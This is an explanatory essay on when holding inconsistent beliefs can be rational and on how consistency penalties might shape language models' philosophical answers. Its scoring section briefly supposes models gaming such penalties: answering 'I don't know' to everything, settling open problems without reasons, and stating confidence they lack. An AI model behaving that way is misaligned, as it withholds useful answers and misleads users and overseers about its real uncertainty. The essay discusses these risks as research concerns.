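# When inconsistent beliefs are rational, and what consistency penalties would do to AI models' philosophical views

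## Inconsistent beliefs, degrees of confidence and consistency penalties

A person's beliefs are inconsistent when they cannot all be true. Philosophers have usually treated inconsistency as a fault in reasoning, to be fixed once noticed, but since the 1960s some have argued that a careful person can see that her beliefs conflict and still be right to keep them all. The dispute belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, and largely concerns four puzzles: the preface, the lottery, the sorites and the liar. It now also bears on how to train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Researchers who want these models to reason well about philosophy have no agreed set of correct answers to train them on, so some propose rewarding a model for giving consistent answers. Whether that is wise depends partly on whether a good reasoner's beliefs are always consistent.

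### Belief, inconsistency and contradiction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes two forms of belief. Full belief is all-or-nothing. A person believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria, believes that it is not, or suspends judgement. Credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A person who is 70 per cent sure that she switched off the gas has a credence of 0.7 that she did.

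An inconsistent set is a set of statements that cannot all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives an example with two statements: George Eliot wrote more than six novels, and George Eliot wrote fewer than four. Adding the statement about Vienna leaves the set inconsistent, though that statement plays no part in the inconsistency. An inconsistent set is minimal if removing any one statement would allow the rest to all be true.

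Philosophical problems often consist of a small minimal inconsistent set in which every member looks plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* discusses a very old example with four members: only a justified belief can justify another belief; no chain of justification is circular; every chain of justification is finite; and some beliefs are justified. At least one of these must be false, but logic alone doesn't determine which, and philosophers have rejected each of the four.

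Holding an inconsistent set of beliefs is different from believing a contradiction, which is a single statement that cannot be true, such as "Eliot wrote more than six novels and she did not". Each of the person's two beliefs about Eliot could be true on its own. They become one impossible belief only if the person joins them with an "and". The rule that permits this is conjunction closure, under which anyone who rationally believes A and rationally believes B may rationally believe "A and B". It is hard to imagine anyone refusing to apply the rule to two beliefs about one novelist, but its application to several hundred beliefs scattered through a book is seriously disputed, and much of the case for rational inconsistency consists in rejecting it.

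Inconsistency looks disastrous because in classical logic, the standard textbook system, a contradiction entails every statement. This rule is called explosion. Suppose that it is raining and that it is not raining. Since it is raining, it is true that either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, because an "or" statement needs only one true half. But it is not raining, so the other half must be true, and the moon is made of cheese. The same argument works for any other statement.

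The usual definition of logical consequence also gives this result. A statement follows from a set if it is true in every possible situation in which all the members of the set are true. The members of an inconsistent set are not all true in any possible situation, so there can be no counterexample, and every statement follows. If a single mistake made someone's beliefs inconsistent, and she believed all the consequences of her beliefs taken together, she would believe everything, and her beliefs would carry no information about the world.

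The derivation uses both halves of the contradiction, so it applies to separate beliefs only if the person may reason from them together. Some logicians use logics without explosion, which are called paraconsistent. A few philosophers go further and hold that some contradictions are true, a view called dialetheism.

### Coherent credences

Credences have their own standard, probabilistic coherence, which requires them to obey the laws of probability. Under these laws, the credences in a statement and its negation must add up to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow should therefore have a credence of 0.3 that it will not. Someone with a credence of 0.51 in each is slightly incoherent.

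The traditional argument that this is a fault treats credences as betting prices. If a person's credence in a statement S is 0.51, then by her own credence 51 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if S is true, because a 0.51 chance of gaining 49 cents exactly balances a 0.49 chance of losing 51 cents. In the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, she also has a credence of 0.51 that S is false, and a bookmaker sells her both this ticket and another, also for 51 cents, that pays $1 if S is false. She spends $1.02 on the pair and gets back exactly $1 whether or not S is true. A set of bets like this, each fair by the person's own credences but together guaranteeing her a loss, is called a Dutch book.

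People do not always bet as their credences suggest. A cautious person may turn down a fair bet because she cannot afford to lose it. For this reason, *Formal Representations of Belief* finds more promise in a version of the argument that does not depend on whether anyone would actually bet. According to this version, if a person would regard all the bets as fair, there is something wrong with her credences themselves.

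Many philosophers connect full belief to credence through the Lockean thesis, named after remarks by John Locke, which says that it is rational to believe a statement exactly when one's rational credence in it reaches some threshold short of certainty. They prefer this to equating full belief with a credence of 1 because people can fully believe a statement without being willing to bet on it at any odds. Someone who fully believes that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth President of the United States may sensibly refuse to risk a million dollars on it to win one dollar, but if her credence were 1, she should accept the bet. Philosophers who hold the Lockean thesis disagree about where the threshold lies and whether it is the same for everybody or varies with the context.

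The Lockean thesis conflicts with conjunction closure. If the threshold for belief is 0.95, a person who follows the Lockean thesis and has a credence of exactly 0.95 in each of two unrelated statements will believe each one. But their credence that both are true will be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which is below the threshold, so they will not believe the two together.

One more tool concerns the credences that people, or models, state aloud. These may differ from the credences they really have, and a proper scoring rule removes the incentive to let them differ. It is a way of scoring stated credences under which stating one's real credence gives the best expected score. The Brier score, the standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is a rule of this type. A forecaster states a number *q* and receives a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the statement turns out true and *q*² if it turns out false.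 If her real credence is *p*, the penalty she should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

and this is smallest when *q* equals *p*. With a real credence of 0.7, honesty carries an expected penalty of 0.21, retreating to 0.5 carries 0.25, and claiming certainty carries 0.30. The squares are essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between the stated number and the truth, honesty would cost 0.42 and false certainty still only 0.30, so the forecaster would do best by exaggerating. A scoring rule of either kind works only where someone eventually finds out whether the statement was true. For a weather forecast that means waiting a day.

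### Four paradoxes

Henry Kyburg set out the lottery paradox in 1961. A fair lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner, so the credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.99. Under the Lockean thesis with a threshold of 0.99, we should believe of each ticket that it will lose. We also believe that one ticket will win, and those 101 beliefs cannot all be true.

In 1965, D. C. Makinson based the preface paradox on a mathematics textbook whose author, Raymond Wilder, apologised in the preface for the errors in the text. Wilder rationally believed each statement he had made in the book. Because he knew he was fallible, he also rationally believed that at least one was false.

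The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, needs only a vague word. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that is not a heap into one. Together, these claims imply that a million grains piled up one at a time are not a heap, though they plainly are.

The liar is the sentence "This sentence is false". If it is true, then it is false, since that is what it means. If it is false, then its meaning matches the facts, so it is true.

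In the lottery paradox, credences of 0.99 that each ticket will lose and 1 that there will be a winner break no law of probability, so no bookmaker can build a Dutch book from them. Only the full beliefs conflict, and it takes all 101 of them, since dropping any one leaves a set that could be true. The preface paradox needs no threshold or numbers. An author can reach it by remembering past mistakes. Wilder was right to expect errors in his book, since its 1982 reprint has three pages of errata. His is also a clear case of an acknowledged inconsistency, one that the holder has noticed, reports, and keeps for a stated reason. The sorites and the liar involve far fewer statements. The liar needs only one sentence, so its trouble cannot come from small risks of error adding up over a long list.

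### Scoring a model's answers

A consistency penalty is a term in training or evaluation that lowers a model's score when its answers to related questions are inconsistent. In the simplest case, a tester asks the model a question and its negation in separate conversations, such as "Are insects conscious?" and "Is it false that insects are conscious?" The model loses a point if it answers yes to both. It loses nothing if it answers yes to either one and no to the other, so the tester doesn't need to know whether insects are conscious.

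Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a consistency penalty in general form as a function that takes a group of questions with the model's answers and returns 0 if the answers fit and −1 if they do not. Whoever writes the function decides what counts as fitting, which might mean that the answers are equivalent or that one follows from another. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, use "consistency training" to mean any procedure that pushes a model towards similar outputs on related inputs without supplying the correct outputs.

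When a model states credences instead of yes and no, the penalty can vary with the size of the inconsistency. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI forecaster that assigns the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance each of winning the same presidential election. The paper measures such inconsistency by the profit a trader could lock in by betting against the forecasts, which is in effect the size of the Dutch book. Credences of 0.5 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation score about 0.0001. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, the threshold for failing the check, so a model whose forecasts vary slightly from one run to the next passes.

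A model can also avoid the yes-or-no penalty by answering "I don't know" to everything. Pres and colleagues warn that training may settle on this kind of over-cautious behaviour. A model could also give consistent answers that are all wrong. One remedy is an anchor, a second training term that scores some answers against known truths.

The consistency penalty appeals to people who work on philosophical questions because few of the answers are known. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld points out in *a preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure* that nobody can say with authority whether insects are conscious, so nobody knows which answer to reward. But people who disagree about the answer often agree about which answers are consistent with each other. For instance, they can agree that a model should never be more confident in "A and B" than in A alone. Such checks also take little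 human effort, because models can write the paraphrases and related questions, and a program can compare the resulting numbers. The larger hope is that training a model to be consistent about philosophy would make it better at philosophy in general, perhaps by teaching it to think the issues through more carefully, but Oesterheld treats this as an open question.

That hope has a precedent in a method philosophers use themselves. John Rawls described a person adjusting her particular judgements and general principles until they fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. If she holds that lying is always wrong, but also judges that one may lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, she has to give up or amend one of the two, and neither has automatic priority. In the wide form of the method, which Rawls favoured, she must also weigh rival principles and the arguments for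 and against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* adds that defenders of the method mostly refuse to screen out inconsistent or unjustified judgements at the start, since deciding what counts as consistent or justified is part of the work. A consistency penalty also pushes beliefs to fit together, but it does not by itself supply the arguments for revising one judgement rather than another.

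Consistency penalties raise two worries. One is premature resolution, where a model gives up one side of an open problem to end the penalty, without having found a reason to reject it. A model that finds every premise of the sorites compelling might learn to state flatly that, at some exact point, adding a single grain makes a heap. The other is misreported uncertainty, where a model's answers no longer match its confidence. A model with a credence of 0.99 in each of a textbook's 300 independent statements might learn to say that the book contains no errors, even though those credences imply only about a 5 per cent chance of that.

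## The case for rational inconsistency: the preface and the lottery

Suppose an author has checked each of the 300 claims in her book well enough to have a credence of 0.99 in it. Suppose also that the claims are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is about 0.049, and the chance of at least one error is therefore

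1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951

With a threshold of 0.95 for full belief, she believes all 300 claims and also believes that at least one of them is false. These 301 beliefs cannot all be true. Yet she has not misjudged her evidence, and her credences obey the laws of probability. She expects about three errors but doesn't know which claims are wrong.

Her defenders think she should leave her beliefs as they are. Almost everything a person believes has a small chance of being false, and over many beliefs these chances add up. Someone who refused to hold any collection of beliefs that probably contained a falsehood would have to give up most of what they had learned from books.

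### The author's evidence

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, argued from the corrections an author has received to earlier books, and added an example from philosophy. A philosopher who announced that all his present philosophical views were correct would seem rash, while one who expects some of them to turn out wrong "is simply being sensible and honest". But the second philosopher's views cannot all be true if his expectation is also true, so his beliefs are inconsistent.

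The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the claims are independent. If all 300 came from a single archive that was either genuine or forged, they would all be true or all be false, and the chance of an error would be only 0.01. Evidence from past books has the advantage of not needing this assumption. An author whose last ten books all turned out to contain mistakes can expect mistakes in the eleventh without knowing how its claims are related.

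Christopher New argued in 1978 that her record should also make her less sure of each claim, since it lowers the probability of every claim equally. Williams (2021), a defender of rational inconsistency, answers that the reduction may be tiny, and that evidence against a conjunction need not count against any of its parts. He imagines drawing one ball from each of three urns, each holding 150 black balls and 50 white ones. Each ball is probably black, with a probability of 0.75, but the probability that all three are black is only about 0.42. The arithmetic of the 300 claims supports him. If each claim has a 0.99 chance of being true, she should expect about three errors per book, so a record of about three errors per book gives her no reason to go below 0.99.

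Makinson's conclusion was more cautious than the paradox's reputation suggests. He tentatively held that each of the author's beliefs is rational but that the set as a whole is not. An author who wants a rational set of beliefs must then change some of them, even though his evidence supports every one, an implication Makinson called "remarkable and perhaps unwelcome". In 2012 he offered criteria for keeping an inconsistent set.

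Later philosophers defended believing the whole set. Peter Klein, in *The Virtues of Inconsistency* (1985), argued that a person can be justified in believing every member of a set she knows to be inconsistent. Richard Foley, in *Working Without a Net* (1993), argued that a strict ban on recognised inconsistency would make people too cautious, because the surest way to obey it is to believe very little. David Christensen, in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), argued that logic requires a rational person's credences to be coherent but does not separately require her full beliefs to be consistent.

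### Lotteries, fair and otherwise

A fair lottery with 300 tickets produces an inconsistent set of the same size, because each ticket has a 299/300 chance of losing, or about 0.997. At the author's threshold of 0.95, 20 tickets would be enough, since each would have a chance of exactly 0.95 of losing.

Raising the threshold does not remove the paradox, because a larger lottery produces it again. Kyburg (2013) restates his paradox in this general form in *Probabilistic Acceptance*. If the threshold is 1 − ε, where ε is the risk of error a person will tolerate in a single belief, then a lottery with 1/ε tickets (rounded up) makes her beliefs inconsistent. This takes 1,000 tickets at a threshold of 0.999 and a million at 0.999999. Only a threshold of 1 avoids the paradox in every lottery, and few beliefs about the world would reach it.

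Unlike the beliefs in the preface puzzle, the beliefs about individual lottery tickets depend on one another. When one ticket loses, each remaining ticket becomes more likely to win, and once 299 have lost, the last is certain to win. The author's credence in her last claim stays at 0.99 even after a fact-checker confirms the other 299. The lottery player is also certain that there will be a winner, because the rules guarantee one, whereas there is a 5 per cent chance that the author's book has no errors and her preface is wrong.

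The two cases also differ in their evidence. The author has documents and witnesses for each of her claims, but the lottery player's belief that ticket 17 will lose rests entirely on the odds. She has learned nothing about ticket 17 that she hasn't also learned about the winning ticket. Some philosophers conclude that before the draw one should believe only that a ticket will very probably lose. Williams is willing to accept this for the lottery, but he thinks odds alone may sometimes justify a full belief. If a friend is terrified that all the oxygen in the room will suddenly collect in one corner, the right thing to tell her is "That won't happen", even though the only evidence is that the probability is extremely small.

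John Pollock, a philosopher who worked on formal models of reasoning, used the dependence between tickets to distinguish the lottery from the preface. In his view, the arguments that each ticket will lose defeat one another, because they are equally strong and together contradict the certainty that some ticket will win. A rational person therefore doesn't believe of any particular ticket that it will lose. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) points out that the same principle, applied to the preface, would leave the author with no justification for any statement in her book. Pollock therefore treats the preface differently, letting the author keep her 300 claims and drop the belief that one of them is wrong.

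Kyburg objects that many real lotteries do not have the dependence Pollock relies on, and credits the point to Scott Goodwin and Eric Neufeld. In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, several tickets can win, or none. If players buy about 42 million tickets, choosing at random and independently from the 13,983,816 possible picks, the expected number of winning tickets is three and the chance of at least one is about 0.95. These figures are almost the same as those for the author's errors. A person who believes that each ticket will lose and that at least one will win is in the same position as the author, except that her evidence consists of odds.

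Kyburg's favourite example is scientific measurement. A scientist can be sure that any single measurement is accurate to within three standard deviations, and equally sure that a thousand such measurements will include at least one that is not. If the errors are normally distributed, one measurement has a 0.9973 chance of falling within that range, and a thousand have about a 0.93 chance of including at least one outside it. People normally respond to an inconsistency by looking for the faulty belief and dropping it, but here there is often no particular measurement to reject, and discarding all thousand would be ridiculous.

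### How large an inconsistent set must be

None of this makes it rational to hold two conflicting beliefs about how many novels George Eliot wrote. Accumulated risk of error can make an inconsistent set of beliefs rational only if the set is large, and how large depends on the threshold for belief.

Take a minimal inconsistent set of *n* statements. In every possible case at least one of them is false, so at most *n* − 1 are true, and the expected number of true ones cannot be more than *n* − 1. For anyone with coherent credences, the expected number of true statements is simply the sum of her credences in them, since a statement with a credence of 0.99 adds 0.99 to the expected total. Therefore

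*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *n* − 1

where *c*₁ is her credence in the first statement, and so on. If all *n* credences reach a threshold *t*, their sum is at least *nt*. So *nt* can be no more than *n* − 1, and

*t* ≤ (*n* − 1)/*n*

No tighter limit is possible. Suppose there are *n* equally likely cases, and the first statement is false only in the first case, the second only in the second case, and so on. Each statement is true in all cases but one, so its probability is (*n* − 1)/*n*. The statements are never all true together, but if any one is removed, the rest are all true in the case where it is false.

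| Statements in the minimal inconsistent set | Highest threshold that all of them can reach |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 301 | 0.997 |

The author's credences add up to about 298 (297 for the claims and 0.951 for the preface), well within the limit of 300.

Rearranging the formula shows that an inconsistent set must have at least 1/(1 − *t*) members for a person with coherent credences to believe every member at a threshold of *t*. The minimum is 20 members for a threshold of 0.95 and 100 for a threshold of 0.99. Kyburg reaches the same figure by proving that if *k* statements each have a probability of at least 1 − ε, their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − *k*ε, whether or not they are independent. Since a contradiction has a probability of 0, it takes at least 1/ε such statements to produce one. James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens, in *The Preface, the Lottery,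 and the Logic of Belief* (1999), used lotteries to measure a person's threshold. If someone believes that her ticket will lose when there are 100 tickets, but suspends judgement when there are 50, her threshold must be above 0.98 and no higher than 0.99.

The set must be minimal because only the statements that contribute to an inconsistency count toward the size that might excuse it. Adding 299 well-known facts to the two beliefs about Eliot produces an inconsistent set of 301 statements, but the inconsistency still comes entirely from those two beliefs, and their credences still cannot both be above 0.5.

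Philosophical puzzles tend to contain few statements, like the four-statement one about justification described earlier. Under the formula, nobody with coherent credences can have a credence above 0.75 in all four. A philosopher who says she is nearly certain of each cannot appeal to the preface, so either her credences are incoherent or she needs a different defence.

### Scoring beliefs by their truth

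So far the argument shows that a person can have inconsistent beliefs while having coherent credences and following the Lockean thesis. A defender of consistency may respond by rejecting the Lockean thesis rather than accepting inconsistency. The accuracy argument answers this objection by starting from the more basic aim of believing what is true and not believing what is false.

Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, gives this aim to an imaginary author who cares about nothing else. She gains an amount *R* for each true belief and loses an amount *W* for each false one, and a statement she does not believe counts for nothing. If the probability of a statement is *p*, the expected score for believing it is

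*Rp* − *W*(1 − *p*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *W*/(*R* + *W*). That fraction is the Lockean threshold, which now follows from how much worse she thinks it is to be wrong than to be right. A threshold of 0.95 means that a false belief costs 19 times what a true one gains.

With *R* at 1 and *W* at 19, each claim in the book of 300 has an expected score of 0.99 − 0.19, or 0.80, and all of them together have an expected score of 240. Believing the preface adds only about 0.02, because its probability is just above the threshold. The author can make her beliefs consistent by giving up the preface, which lowers her expected score by about 0.02, or by giving up one of the claims, which lowers it by 0.80. Believing the preface adds more as the book grows. With 500 such claims, the chance of an error is about 0.993, and believing the preface has an expected score of 0.87,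 more than any single claim contributes.

Easwaran uses a comparison that doesn't require probabilities, which avoids the objection that an expected score is only as good as the probabilities behind it. One set of beliefs dominates another if it scores at least as well in every possible case and better in some. A person whose beliefs are dominated can tell, without knowing the facts, that some other set would score at least as well and might score better. He shows that some inconsistent sets are not dominated by any other set.

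Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla run a race that exactly one of them will win. Each true belief scores 1 point, and each false one loses 1.5. The table compares three sets of beliefs and gives each set's average score if the runners are equally likely to win.

| Beliefs | Anna wins | Ben wins | Carla wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anna will not win; Ben will not win | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.33 |
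| None of the three will win, believed of each separately | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whoever wins, the inconsistent set in the bottom row contains two true beliefs and one false one, which is better than having no beliefs. The consistent pair in the middle row does better if Carla wins and worse otherwise, so it doesn't dominate the inconsistent set either.

Easwaran uses a short proof to rule out every other rival. If one set of beliefs dominated another, it would have the higher expected score under any assignment of probabilities that gave each case some chance. So a set with the best possible expected score under even one such assignment cannot be dominated. The beliefs about the race meet this condition. If the runners are equally likely to win, each belief has a probability of 2/3, above the threshold of 0.6 that these scores imply. If each false belief loses more than 2 points, the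 threshold rises above 2/3 and the person with no beliefs about the race scores higher whichever runner wins. The earlier table gives this cutoff for *n* = 3.

The probabilities in the proof are only a tool for calculation. On Easwaran's account, the preface writer need not have any credences at all. Easwaran suggests that full beliefs may be the real mental states and credences a convenient summary of them. So someone who doubts that people carry precise numbers in their heads can still accept this defence of the preface.

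Some logical requirements still hold under this scoring. If believing a falsehood lowers the score more than believing a truth raises it, then believing both a statement and its negation always lowers the total, and the person would do better to believe neither. Someone who believes a statement but not one of its consequences would score at least as well by believing the consequence instead, since it is true whenever the statement is, and perhaps in other cases too. But the scoring does not require her to believe what follows only from several of her beliefs taken together.

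Easwaran and Branden Fitelson developed the fuller argument in *Accuracy, Coherence, and Evidence* (2015). They consider a person who takes a side on every question under discussion, and they compare sets of judgements by how many are false. Her judgements are dominated exactly when they include a subset in which at least half the judgements are false in every possible case, and more than half in some. She could then reverse every judgement in that subset and never do worse, and sometimes do better. The author's 301 beliefs contain no such subset, since it is possible for just one of them to be false. Every consistent set also passes the test, so the requirement is strictly weaker than consistency.

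All these results depend on how the score treats a set of beliefs. *Dutch Strategies Accuracy Dominance Lockean Beliefs and their Plannings* (2025) names three assumptions behind what it calls the Easwaran–Dorst theorem, the general result about which sets have the best expected accuracy. The most contestable is additivity, which makes a set's score the sum of its members' scores and so rules out an extra penalty when the set is certain to contain a falsehood. A defender of consistency could add such a penalty, but it would be hard to justify as a concern for truth. An author who drops her preface still expects three false beliefs and still has a 95 per cent chance of having at least one. Keeping the preface raises the expected number from 3 to about 3.05 and makes at least one falsehood certain, but it also very probably gives her one more true belief.

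### Giving up conjunction closure

The author's case becomes a paradox only with a rule for combining beliefs, called conjunction closure. The paradox rests on four assumptions: she rationally believes each claim in her book, she rationally believes that at least one of them is false, conjunction closure holds, and nobody can rationally believe an outright contradiction. Closure lets her join the first claim to the second, the result to the third, and so on until she has a single rational belief that everything in the book is true. Joining that belief to the one in the preface gives her a rational belief in a contradiction, which the fourth assumption rules out.

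The first two assumptions rest on ordinary good evidence, and both are hard to reject. An author who withdrew any of her claims would have to withdraw all 300, since the evidence for each is equally good, and every other author would have to do the same. An author who kept the claims but refused to believe that there was an error would be ignoring her own record. Few people want to drop the assumption about contradictions, and those who do have reasons unrelated to the preface case, so closure is the remaining candidate for rejection.

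Closure also fails to account for accumulating risk, which is direct evidence against it. In the book of 300 claims, the author has a credence of 0.99 in each claim but only 0.049 in their conjunction, and closure still requires her to believe the conjunction. With the scores used above, that belief has an expected score of about −18. If a learned society offered a prize for the first history book without an error, closure would require her to believe that her book qualified, and she could plan on receiving the money. Christensen argues against closure from cases like this, where the conclusion is bad by the author's own standards and by anyone else's.

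The rule seems obvious because people usually test it on two or three beliefs, and Kyburg's theorem explains why it works so well for small numbers. If five statements each have a credence of 0.99, their conjunction has a credence of at least 0.95, so someone whose threshold for belief is 0.95 can safely combine any five of them. She goes wrong only if she ignores the small drop in credence that each added statement can cause.

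On Kyburg's account, to accept a statement is to treat it as true within a certain range of decisions. A person whose choices never involve stakes more lopsided than 3 to 1 can treat a probability of 0.75 as certainty. This saves her the trouble of calculating, and she never faces a bet on which the difference would matter. Suppose a scientist accepts two conclusions, each with a 1 per cent risk of error. She may rely on either one where the stakes are no more lopsided than about 100 to 1. The risk that at least one is wrong can be as high as 2 per cent, so she may rely on both together only up to about 50 to 1. Each further conclusion narrows the range, until there are no decisions in which it would be sensible to assume them all.

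Without closure, explosion also no longer commits the author to believing everything. No two of her beliefs contradict each other, and she would have to combine hundreds of them to derive a contradiction. She can still draw conclusions from any single belief with full confidence, and from a handful with slightly less. Kyburg adds that no statement of the form "S and not S" ever has a high probability, so a person who believes only what is probable will never accept one.

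Those who want to keep closure, and consistency with it, can add a condition to the threshold rule. Kyburg examines several conditions and finds that they lead to strange beliefs. One is to accept any probable statement unless it conflicts with those already accepted. In a lottery of 300 tickets, a person who follows this rule and considers the tickets in order will believe that the first 299 will lose and that number 300 will win. If she starts from the other end, she will believe that ticket 1 will win. Keith Lehrer proposed instead accepting a statement only if it is more probable than any statement that competes with it. If the tickets have slightly different chances, a person can apply his rule repeatedly, rejecting the least likely winner each time, until she believes that the most favoured ticket will win, even if its chance is barely more than 1 in 300. In both cases her beliefs are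 consistent because she has adopted one that is almost certainly false.

These arguments don't settle what "belief" ought to mean. In *Are there counterexamples to the consistency*, Littlejohn (2024) suggests that the parties may have different attitudes in mind, and he sensibly argues only that inconsistency can be rational for at least one important kind of belief. If believing something means treating it as settled in all one's reasoning, closure follows from the definition, and the preface author does not strictly believe her 300 claims. But she asserts them in print and answers questions about them on the basis of some attitude towards them, and the case against closure for that attitude is very strong.

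### Williams's Modesty

Not everyone will give up closure, and Williams looks for a case of rational inconsistency that survives even if the rule is correct. He begins by refining Makinson's case. As it stands, he argues, the author's belief that her book contains an error is consistent with all the claims she has in mind, because the error might be in a statement she has overlooked. She could rule this out by writing out every claim and denying their conjunction, but the preface would then be longer than the book. Nor could anyone hold such a long sentence in mind, and Williams assumes that people cannot believe what they cannot think.

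A pub quiz gives a cleaner example. A contestant has memorised the capitals of 196 countries from an expert's list. Her memory is very good, so she has excellent evidence for each answer. But she has often written out the list and checked it against the original, and many times she found at least one mistake. After reciting all 196 capitals she adds, "But I'm sure that at least one of these statements is wrong." "These" refers to exactly the statements she has just made, so the 197 statements cannot all be true. She can believe the last one without thinking of all the others at once.

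An objection from Doris Olin, a philosopher who wrote a 2003 book on paradox, applies to this contestant. If closure holds, the contestant may combine 195 of her answers, all but Kabul, with her belief that one of the 196 is wrong, and conclude that Kabul is not the capital of Afghanistan. She then has a justified belief that it is the capital and a justified belief that it is not, which everyone agrees is unacceptable.

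Williams agrees, and explains why a contradictory pair is worse than a long inconsistent list. At most half of the beliefs in the pair can be true, while all but one on the list might be. Evidence for one member of the pair is evidence against the other, but the contestant's past mistakes are not evidence against Kabul in particular. If she holds a contradictory pair of beliefs about Kabul, she should reconsider that question, and suspend judgement if she cannot answer it. If she notices only that her list of 197 statements is inconsistent, she can't tell which answer to reconsider, and if the inconsistency were a reason to drop one answer, it would be an equally good reason to drop all the others.

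Williams's solution uses a belief he calls Modesty: "My beliefs, excluding this one, contain at least one false belief." Anyone who has often discovered mistakes among her past beliefs has excellent evidence for Modesty. It also makes her total set of beliefs inconsistent, since if Modesty is true, at least one of the others is false. To turn this into a contradictory pair in Olin's way, she would have to conjoin all her other beliefs but one and see that the conjunction and Modesty together rule out the one she omitted. No human being can do this, because many of her beliefs are unconscious, others come and go as she looks around the room, and each attempt to list them would create new beliefs about the list. Closure may be a good rule, but she is never in a position to apply it. He concludes that rationality can require a person to have inconsistent beliefs and to recognise that they are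 inconsistent.

He argues more tentatively for a variant without the exclusion: "My beliefs, including this one, contain at least one false belief." If a person believed this and it were false, all her beliefs would be true, including this one, which is a contradiction. So if she believes it, it must be true, and some other belief of hers must be false. The variant resembles the liar sentence, but being true does not make it false, because the false belief can be one of the others.

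Modesty escapes Olin's objection, but only by relying on the limits of human memory and attention. It would not protect a being that could list all its beliefs and reason from the whole list. It also would not protect any short, explicit list, such as a set of answers that a tester has collected from a language model and can feed into a program. The defence of the quiz contestant, whose 197 statements are all explicit, still depends on rejecting closure.

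## The case that rational beliefs must be consistent

Defenders of consistency can admit that an inconsistent set of beliefs sometimes contains more truths than any consistent one. Richard Foley illustrates this with a game in which nine of ten cups hide a pea. A player wins $1 for each cup she calls correctly and loses $1 for each mistake. If she says "pea" every time, she will make exactly one mistake and win $8. If she calls one cup empty, she wins $10 if she picks the right one and $6 otherwise, an average of $6.40. Clarke agrees in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*. He thinks it is shallow to object to inconsistent beliefs merely because they cannot all be true, and that a deeper objection comes from the way arguments work.

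### What arguments would lose

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Anyone who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion therefore has inconsistent beliefs, which seems to be why valid arguments persuade people. Suppose someone believes that causing needless suffering is wrong, that factory farming causes needless suffering, and that factory farming is not wrong. A critic who points out the conflict expects her to change one of these beliefs. If inconsistency were not a fault, she could admit the conflict and keep all three. A reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by deriving a contradiction from it and other things the opponent accepts, would fail in the same way. Clarke challenges anyone who permits some inconsistent beliefs to give a separate explanation of why other valid arguments are compelling.

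Defenders of rational inconsistency can explain why short arguments have force. If a person has coherent credences and gives each of the two premises about farming a credence of 0.95, her credence in the conclusion must be at least 0.90, so she cannot also believe its denial. Only arguments with many uncertain premises lose their force, and arguably they should.

Lissia and Sprenger (2024) raise a harder problem in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*. Rejecting conjunction closure does not remove the preface paradox, because modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", is enough to recreate it. The writer of the 300-claim book believes that at least one of her claims is false. In classical logic this is equivalent to a long conditional: if claim 1 is true, then if claim 2 is true, and so on up to claim 299, then claim 300 is false. She believes claim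 1, so modus ponens lets her remove the first "if". After 299 such steps she believes that claim 300 is false, while still believing that it is true, and she has never joined two beliefs with an "and".

The answer is again that risk accumulates. Her credence in the conditional starts at 0.951, drops just below her threshold of 0.95 after two steps, and ends at 0.01. But this answer restricts what may be the most basic rule of reasoning. Lissia and Sprenger argue that we have full beliefs as well as credences in order to identify what we regard as true, so at least some laws of logic should apply to those beliefs. A person who must keep track of the risk at every step also loses much of the convenience of outright belief.

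### Whether the author believes there is an error

If giving up these rules is too great a loss, the preface paradox needs another solution. One possibility is that the author's beliefs were consistent all along. Clarke imagines a historian, Jennifer, who has just finished a series of lectures. A Professor Socrates accuses her of arrogance, saying that since she has made many claims and retracts none of them, she must think she has made no mistakes. The accusation is absurd, and Jennifer can reasonably answer that she never claimed to be free of error. Clarke argues that if her beliefs were inconsistent, the natural reply would be to admit the inconsistency and defend it, but she instead denies that there is any conflict.

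Clarke explains this by arguing that what a person believes depends on which possibilities she is taking seriously. He supposes that she ranks possible situations by plausibility, and that she believes a statement in a given context if it is true in all the most plausible situations she takes seriously in that context. While Jennifer lectures, she considers only what might have happened in history, and her claims hold in the most plausible of those possibilities. When she writes the preface, she also considers the possibility that she has made a mistake somewhere, and finds this more plausible than a perfect book. In that context she believes that there is an error and no longer fully believes her individual claims, though she still thinks each very likely. Clarke requires consistency only within a context, which is enough to preserve the force of arguments because people consider an argument's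 premises and conclusion together.

The drawback of this account is that Jennifer stops believing every claim in her book whenever she thinks about her own fallibility, and starts believing them again when the next question is about the fifteenth century. Williams's quiz contestant is a harder case for the account. She recites 196 capitals and immediately adds that one of her answers is wrong. If someone then asks whether Kabul is the capital of Afghanistan, she will say yes without having changed her mind about anything.

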